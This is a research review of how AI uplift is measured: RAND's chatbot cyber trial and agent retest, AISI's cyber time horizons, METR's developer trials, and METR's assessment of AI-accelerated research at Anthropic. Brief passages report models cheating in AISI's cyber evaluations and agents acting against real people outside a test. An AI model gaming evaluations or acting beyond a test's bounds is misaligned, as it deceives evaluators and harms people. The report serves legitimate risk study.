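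He also warns that such trials could understate how much a model will eventually help an attacker, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it well and other people may later build tools that make it more useful. Trials with teams of experts will be harder to design, and he wants researchers to start piloting them now. He advises companies to build their safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because the filters that block dangerous biology questions probably took months to develop.

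### What has changed since mid-2025

Anthropic no longer waits for proof that novices can succeed before applying safeguards. In April 2026 it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, and it applied the matching safeguards anyway. It judged the model to be below CB-2 because of weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement. Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5, a later model, but said that placing it below CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

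The company made these decisions itself, based on expert opinion and exercises on paper. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.1, notes that the debate has shifted to whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The reviewers urge Anthropic to run more tests with human participants, develop new ones with outside groups and commission independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers know, the newest automated test for CB-2 dates from May 2026.

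The safeguards can block harmless biology questions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed its Fable models to offer abilities of this level to the general public, because people could misuse the unprotected versions to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions makes Fable 5 hand the conversation over to a weaker model. A student may therefore be unable to get an answer about an ordinary experiment because of a danger that no laboratory trial has yet confirmed. However, nearly 90% of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues, who used mid-2025 models, reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards of the time.

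Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial, and two predictions of the result already conflict. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to finish the core workflow in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues, who had read the transcripts, think newer models could produce a larger uplift. A repeat with 76 people in each group would probably detect a jump to 20% but would be very unlikely to distinguish 7% from 5%.

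## The RAND trial on cyberattacks and its retest with AI agents

Active Site has not yet repeated its laboratory trial with newer models, but RAND, a non-profit research institute, has done something close to a repeat for cyberattacks. It ran a randomised trial with 2025 chatbots, then gave the same challenges to AI agents a few months later. People with chatbots mostly failed the hard challenges, while the agents solved all of them.

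### The trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests advanced models, commissioned the trial to find out how much AI helps attackers who aren't experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices, and others had a technical background, in some cases including cybersecurity. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half worked without AI.

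RAND built three simulated attacks on practice systems. Each was a chain of questions that took participants through an attack from start to finish. Security specialists call these capture-the-flag challenges because players prove they succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. Participants had eight hours.

The uplift in completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant for any skill tier. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants.

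The trial was too small to measure the 18-point gain well. If half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and 58% finished the chain with AI and 40% without, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −4 to +40 points. The 13-point gap between the gains of novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the chance variation of four groups. With the same group sizes, its interval would run from about −18 to +44. Other studies have found that AI helps the least skilled most. Aguirre and colleagues think their result may be another instance, but they call the evidence limited.

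The results on the harder chains, which almost nobody finished, are hard to interpret for a different reason. If almost nobody finishes in either group, the measured uplift is about zero, even if AI helped people get much further. Suppose a chain has five steps, and AI raises the chance of completing each step from 30% to 50%. The chance of finishing the chain then rises about 13-fold, from 0.2% (0.30⁵) to 3% (0.50⁵). In a group of 78 people, that means two or three finishers instead of none, a difference too small to distinguish from luck in a trial of this size.

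AI helped novices most on the early questions in a chain, where it seems to have given them some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, to distinguish it from a boost on every task. It could matter even if few beginners finish an attack, because those who don't give up make more attempts. RAND advises companies' security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers.

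Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't statistically significant either. The comparisons also include only people who finished, and AI may have changed who did. If it helped some weaker novices finish, the finishers with AI were less skilled on average than those without it, and the comparison understates how much time AI saved.

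Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the uplift from AI products with their safeguards on, whereas Active Site had the usual filters switched off for its biology trial. An attacker with an open-weight model would meet fewer refusals. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models in 2026, safeguards hardly got in the way, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

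### The retest with agents

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and the retest on 25 June. In the retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and model usage cost less than $20 for the whole set.

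The researchers wrote simple instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what technical people with a chatbot and eight hours could not. Most of the alarm that spring was about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users, but Sonnet and Opus 4.6 were open to the public. Opus 4.6 had come out in February, the month after the trial ended, so the trial's results were out of date before RAND published them.

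In one case an agent found and used the progress that a different model had already made on the same target. This saved time and money, so the figures for that run look slightly better than they should. The case also suggests that a company that only partly repairs its systems after a break-in could be an easy target for the next agent.

Part of the jump occurs because a model must complete every step in a chain to succeed. If its success rate on each of five steps rises from 50% to 95%, its success rate on the whole chain rises from 3% to 77%. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like years of failure followed by sudden success.

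### Helping a person and replacing one

In the trial, the model gave advice and a person did the work, so mistakes could occur at each human step, as in the case of the woman with the headache. With an agent, the person states a goal and waits while the agent carries out the steps, reads the results and tries again.

A novice's chance of success with an agent is then roughly

share of novices who can set the agent up × the agent's own success rate.

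If 60% of novices can install the agent and it solves 95% of challenges, about 57% of novices will succeed, however little they know about security. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some people will still find the agent daunting to install, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because a chatbot can talk people through the installation.

A trial of human uplift can miss this change because researchers have to choose the product before they recruit anyone. RAND's trial tested chatbots, and its result may well be right for them, but it provides little evidence about agents. Participants can also keep a trial from showing what a model can do, as the novices often did in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

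Trials also tend to count successes per person, but the harm from cyberattacks also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose one attacker needs a working day for each attempt and succeeds one time in ten. In a five-day week he can expect half a success. Another attacker runs 20 agents at once, each of which takes an hour per attempt and has the same success rate. In one eight-hour day she makes 160 attempts and can expect 16 successes. If a trial gave each participant one attempt, both would have a 10% success rate, and the trial would show no uplift.

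Human trials are still useful where people have to do the work by hand, as in a biology laboratory, but in hacking the model now carries out most of the steps.

However, RAND changed both the model and the way of using it at the same time. Some of AISI's results help to separate the two effects. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI had already tested models as agents in simulated networks called cyber ranges. In one range with nine flags, the models of the time could increasingly reach the easiest of the first three but rarely the other two. So participants with agents instead of chatbots would probably still have struggled on RAND's harder chains in the autumn of 2025. The software around a model matters too. AISI raised one model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten points just by improving its instructions and tools.

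### No novices and no defenders

RAND's own researchers ran Claude Code in the retest, so it isn't an uplift trial, which would have compared new novices using the agent with a fresh control group. The researchers gave deliberately naive instructions, but people who designed a challenge can recognise a stalled run more easily than a beginner can. A new control group would hardly have changed the results on the harder chains, since almost everyone without an agent had failed. The lack of novices is a more serious gap, although *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a real case in which a beginner breached 14 companies this way.

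A 2026 hacking contest suggests that beginners may be slow to adopt AI agents, even if they have the most to gain from them. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* describes the contest, which was held by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. Seventeen of the top 25 teams used agents, while weaker teams mostly did not. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the contest can't show who gains most from it.

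RAND's targets were also passive. Nobody was watching the systems or would have cut off an agent that behaved suspiciously. AISI's ranges had the same weakness in mid-2026, since an agent that set off an alarm faced no penalty. How much this matters depends on how well agents avoid detection, and the evidence on that is more reassuring. In September 2026 Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared two OpenAI models in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every simulated network attack, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests of evasion, the newer model scored 52% and the older one 51%. GPT-6 Astra also failed against fully hardened targets.

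An attack-only test leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. A company can use the same agent to find and fix weaknesses in its own network. AISI's engineers have used frontier models to look for faulty settings on the institute's own research platform. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and RAND's retest can't show which. The retest does weaken any argument that relies on attackers lacking skill. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already.

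In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read the record of a run, even when the model solved the challenge, before treating the score as a measure of skill.

### How fast cyber time horizons double

RAND compared two points in time, while AISI has a longer series of time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete at a given success rate. AISI's tasks are short, self-contained cyber challenges. Experts were timed on over a third of them, and for the rest AISI relies on experts' estimates of how long they would take.

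In its December 2025 report, AISI wrote that the horizon at a 50% success rate had risen from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. It put the doubling time at roughly eight months and called that an upper bound, so progress might be faster. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate was 4.7 months by February 2026. That estimate uses an 80% success rate and covers the period since late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

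A horizon that doubles every eight months grows almost threefold in a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows almost sixfold. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals on an independent estimate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the results.

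| Estimate | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Since early 2023 | 50% | About 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| AISI, using METR's software tasks | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

Two models from the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above AISI's trend. In May the institute couldn't yet tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its test was also becoming too easy to measure the strongest models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

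AISI got usable figures partly by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Without the limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models from different years comparable, but it is low. AISI puts the price of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens would cost around $2, and a criminal who expects a ransom would surely spend more.

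In the summer of 2026 AISI repeated the analysis with 50 million tokens per task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, this raised the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend for models from the previous year became about 60% steeper. If the 4.7-month trend steepened by the same amount, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, but the 4.7-month trend covers a longer period, so the two figures don't combine exactly. The 14 hours is also partly extrapolation, because the longest task in the set in May was 12 hours.

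A doubling time therefore depends on both the models and the test budget. The eight-month figure now looks much too long, but it was still AISI's newest published estimate when RAND's trial ended in January 2026.

AISI then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of its tests acted against real people outside the test. It could not resume most testing until around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

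The newest result came on 1 December 2026, from a cyber range called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no weak path built in for models to find, and its security was stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public wouldn't get the same performance.

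The range took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6 Astra is also the model that failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets, so testers differ on what counts as a well-defended network.

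Open-weight models are some months behind. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges, a lag of four to seven months. Anyone could therefore download a model close to the one in RAND's retest in the same month that RAND published the retest.

### What RAND recommends

In their recommendations on measurement, Aguirre and colleagues ask researchers to agree on standard measures of uplift in hacking and to make studies of people working with AI a normal part of testing. They also recommend concentrating on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Measuring uplift on these tasks would address the problem with the harder chains, where counting finished attacks hid any progress along the way.

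After the retest, Sperisen and colleagues added that tests need defenders who can detect an attack and respond to it. Such tests cost much more to build, and testers would have to report the defenders' skill along with the model's score, because a model that beats a tired night team may not beat a bank's best one.

RAND also wants regulators to require developers to report the potential uplift from their models. The usefulness of this evidence-seeking policy would depend on its details. In early 2026, a developer could have complied by running a careful chatbot trial and truthfully reporting no significant uplift in completing an attack. A better rule would also require the developer to run its newest agent on the trial's tasks and publish the result. RAND's retest suggests that model usage for this can cost less than $20, though staff time costs more.

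The last measurement proposal is a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI models to actual cyberattacks. AI companies have records of what people asked their models to do, and the specialists who investigate break-ins have records of what happened to the victims, so matching a request to an attack requires both sets of records.

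## METR's productivity experiments with software developers

Half the participants in RAND's trial agreed to work without AI, but many software developers no longer will, which makes it hard to measure how much AI helps them. METR has been trying to measure this since early 2025, partly because faster programming could speed up AI research. It studied that speedup directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

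### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who help maintain large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. If developers had defined their tasks after the coin flip, someone using AI might have split one job into three and looked three times as productive.

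The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw gap was 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted it because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions.

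The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had needed 80 minutes but had needed 119. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%.

Developers' predictions of how long individual tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6). But the developers misjudged the effect of AI, perhaps because nobody does the same task both with and without it to compare.

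Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they had less to gain from help. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount, so inexperience with the tool doesn't seem to explain the slowdown.

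### What people made of the slowdown

Fortune presented the result as a challenge to the claim that AI was making workplaces more efficient. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026), a blog post, says that people who liked the result used it to "dunk on hype", while those who hated it called the method garbage. A commenter in the forum thread *Wunan's Shortform* used it to question a reported estimate by Anthropic's researchers that Claude Opus 4.5 made them two to three times faster. The commenter argued that if developers in the trial had overestimated how much AI helped them, Anthropic's researchers probably had too.

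The 40-point gap is a fair reason to distrust such reports, but it can't show how inaccurate they are. It comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools, and researchers with a much better model might be exaggerating a real gain.

The slowdown supports a narrower conclusion than many people drew from it. Becker and colleagues warned that it might not apply to small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models could soon reverse it. One developer who took part in February was struck by how much the models had improved since then, as described in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. Another trial might have produced a very different result even with the same models. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumed that results vary between studies as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, a repeat could find that developers using AI took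 anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability that AI slowed developers down on average was between 66% and 79%.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Many of the new developers came from smaller and younger projects. METR also cut the pay to $50 an hour.

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
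|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, follow-up | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, follow-up | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, and METR said in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the data gave an unreliable signal anyway. Another blog post, *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), warns that the new figures do not show an 18% productivity boost, despite some people's claims online.

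The main problem was that developers didn't want their tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. More of them declined to take part because this would apply to half their work. Among those who joined, METR found that between 30% and 50% were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another submitted tasks but completed none of those assigned to be done without AI. The lower pay probably made this worse, though METR thinks the developers' higher expectations of AI were the bigger cause.

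The time spent on a task had also become harder to measure. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 50 minutes while it runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking its code. The task would have taken her an hour by hand. AI appears to have increased her time by 17% if she records the full 70 minutes, but to have cut it by 67% if she records only the 20 minutes she spent on the task herself.

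METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were only "very weak evidence" for how much. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the speedup more firmly, as "material acceleration". The direction of the effect is easier to defend than its size, because METR knows which way the missing tasks probably bias the result and has interviews with the developers.

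METR's correction spread less widely than its original result. *AI-driven Software Development* (June 2026) still treats the slowdown as "an important counterpoint" to studies that found gains. The blogger behind *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* remembered the first result being everywhere, but found the February update only some time after METR published it.

### How missing tasks hide the gain

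Suppose developers withhold a third of their tasks, and AI would save 50% of the time on those but only 4% on the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long by hand, the true average saving is

(1/3 × 50%) + (2/3 × 4%) ≈ 19%.

The trial measures only the tasks that developers submit, so its result is 4%. Random assignment doesn't correct for this selection, because it makes the two groups alike only within the tasks that enter the trial.

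Now suppose a better model saves 80% of the time on the tasks where AI is most useful, and developers withhold half their work from the trial. The true saving rises to 42%, but the trial's estimate stays at 4%. In the extreme case, nobody will work without AI and the trial can't produce an estimate. Once people depend on a tool, a control group is hard to find, so uplift can become hardest to measure when it is largest.

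In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) pooled all the developers and found a 6% time saving. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. The estimate rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half the work was missing from the data and that the missing half resembled the most AI-friendly tasks and the developer who gained most.

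TFD offers this as a rough exercise, not a best guess. The assumption that half the tasks were withheld is itself a guess, because METR knows what share of developers withheld tasks but not what share of tasks they withheld. The correction also can't go far beyond the gains already in the data, so if many of the missing tasks were like the one that shrinks from 20 hours to two, even 20% would be much too low.

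METR could solve part of the problem by going back to paying developers $150 an hour, but at that rate the 20-hour task costs $3,000 without AI and $300 with it. Control groups become more expensive as AI improves.

This problem mostly affects people who already rely on AI. Active Site could still find novices to work in a laboratory without it, because the novices had no habit to give up. Biologists who use AI every day may be harder to recruit, which is a reason to start soon on the expert trials that Righetti wants.

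### Other ways to measure

METR listed several alternatives. Short, intensive trials with better pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. METR could also assign AI use by developer instead of by task, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

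Transcript analysis can estimate time savings without a control group. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a METR researcher collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven colleagues had run in January 2026. A language model estimated from each transcript how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. The researcher divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed something. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 times to about 13 times. The person with the highest estimate usually ran more than two main agents at once, while the others mostly ran one.

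METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit because people use Claude Code where they expect it to help, and the rest of their day may not speed up at all. If someone codes four times faster for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings, they finish in eight hours what would have taken 20 without AI, an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

People using AI also do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In one person's sample, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI, a research group that used language models to make similar estimates, calls its own result an upper bound for the same reason, since engineers without AI would build less or build something different. METR could check its language model's estimates against only 34 human ones. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human estimates,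 and usually too high.

Between February and April 2026, METR directly asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. These can differ. If AI lets a researcher build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, the work is much faster, but the project may hardly benefit. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how the question was worded.

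A threefold speed-up means 67% less time, a far larger saving than either figure from the follow-up trial. Some of that gap must come from the tasks and people missing from the trial, and some probably from wishful thinking. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

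*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) measured productivity from work records rather than by asking people. It used 300 million work events from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, so firms that hadn't yet adopted them could act as a comparison group. Coding became more productive, but the gain didn't fully reach the firms' software output. With agents, review was the bottleneck because colleagues took longer to check the code and sent more of it back for changes. Firms choose when to adopt, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would provide. But it shows why even a perfect measure of coding speed could overstate what a firm gains.

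Researchers haven't settled on which productivity measure to prefer. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures related to productivity in research on AI coding assistants, with a single study typically using five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

### Two newer trials

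On 30 November 2026 METR published a pilot that avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours of their own working time to make the same model-training script run faster. METR chose the task, so participants could not withhold it. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

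The pilot measures how much the newer model improves on the older one, but not how much either helps compared with working without AI. Researchers could multiply the results of a series of such comparisons, but the first would still need people working without AI, and a result on one task may not carry over to others. The post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests a broader test in which engineers are paid to do the same set of about 50 tasks with each new model, at a cost of roughly $10,000 per model. Each round would need different engineers, since anyone who had seen a task before would be faster at it.

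The other approach is to find people who haven't adopted AI yet. In March 2026 Anthropic recruited social scientists who weren't using coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months the group given Claude Code had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to some.

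However, 35% of the researchers in the control group reported using AI for data analysis, compared with 42% of those who got Claude Code, so the trial compared more AI use with somewhat less. People who haven't adopted AI may also differ from early adopters, and there are fewer of them every month. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October.

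## METR's measurement of research speed inside Anthropic

The social scientists in Anthropic's trial worked with a product that anyone could buy. Anthropic's own researchers also use unreleased models to help build the next ones, and no public survey or usage index records this work. If each model makes its successor easier to build, the models' abilities could grow much faster inside the company than outsiders could tell from its product launches.

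In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal access. METR assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI, and published its assessment on 5 November.

### Eleven weeks of access

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to build a model).

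According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR worked only from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. It did learn when each model had become available to most employees, so it could put the unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones.

Anthropic didn't pay METR for the work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees, although AI companies give it access and free tokens. METR spent most of Anthropic's tokens on data analysis. The need for access probably puts more pressure on METR than money does, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised a company's redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict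 reviewed the person's work.

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. Partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on that question.

### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. Anthropic therefore uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a method from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, says Anthropic's version (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

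The method is item response theory, which test designers also use to compare students who sat different exams. In its simplest form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. A program estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, so not every model has to be tested on every benchmark.

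Analysts then plot the scores against time and fit a line that can bend at a chosen date. The acceleration is

slope after the bend ÷ slope before it.

METR put the bend in the trend at October 2025. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since then as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that it leaves out the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. METR also tried other reasonable analyses, such as ones with different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range is a better guide to the uncertainty.

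Assumptions about difficulty affect the estimated acceleration because nobody knows whether a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's best score rises from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 129 in the next. The acceleration is 1.9 (19 ÷ 10) if all points are equal. If each point above 110 represents only 60% as much improvement as one below it, the acceleration is about 1.1 (19 × 0.6 ÷ 10).

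Including the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that it also defeats the argument, still possible with public models alone, that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and the underlying trend hasn't changed.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, making its later rise look steeper than it was, in which case 1.4 is probably closer to the truth. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so including their scores would understate a real acceleration.

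Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, a judgement based partly on evidence it couldn't publish. It wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team held this view.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic could have sped up for reasons other than AI, such as hiring more people or buying more chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thinks such factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. It calls this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the answer.

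One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, with good reason, since the developers in its 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

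A researcher who works 12 times faster doesn't produce better models 12 times faster. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still wait weeks for computing time, and its result may be useless. METR also found that AI by itself couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

"Twice as fast as before" is also a different claim from "twice as fast as without AI". If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2).

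### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

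According to METR, Anthropic said it withheld the material because it was confidential and could help rival developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He gave a similar reason for it, adding that the details were commercially sensitive.

This is a reasonable safety argument, because publishing methods for faster research could speed up the whole industry. But a company that wanted only to protect its business would make many of the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

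The redactions most weaken the claims about causes. The benchmark result and its weaknesses are public, but METR's main reasons for attributing most of the present acceleration to AI are not. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take that largely on trust, because METR's main reasons for it are not public either.

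Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. A second team with the same access could at least show whether independent readers reach the same conclusion. Mowshowitz supports the more forceful remedy of having Congress subpoena the company.

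### Whether Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold

On the same day METR published a shorter document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The risk report, published in August, covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

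Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the July version as having two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
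- The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

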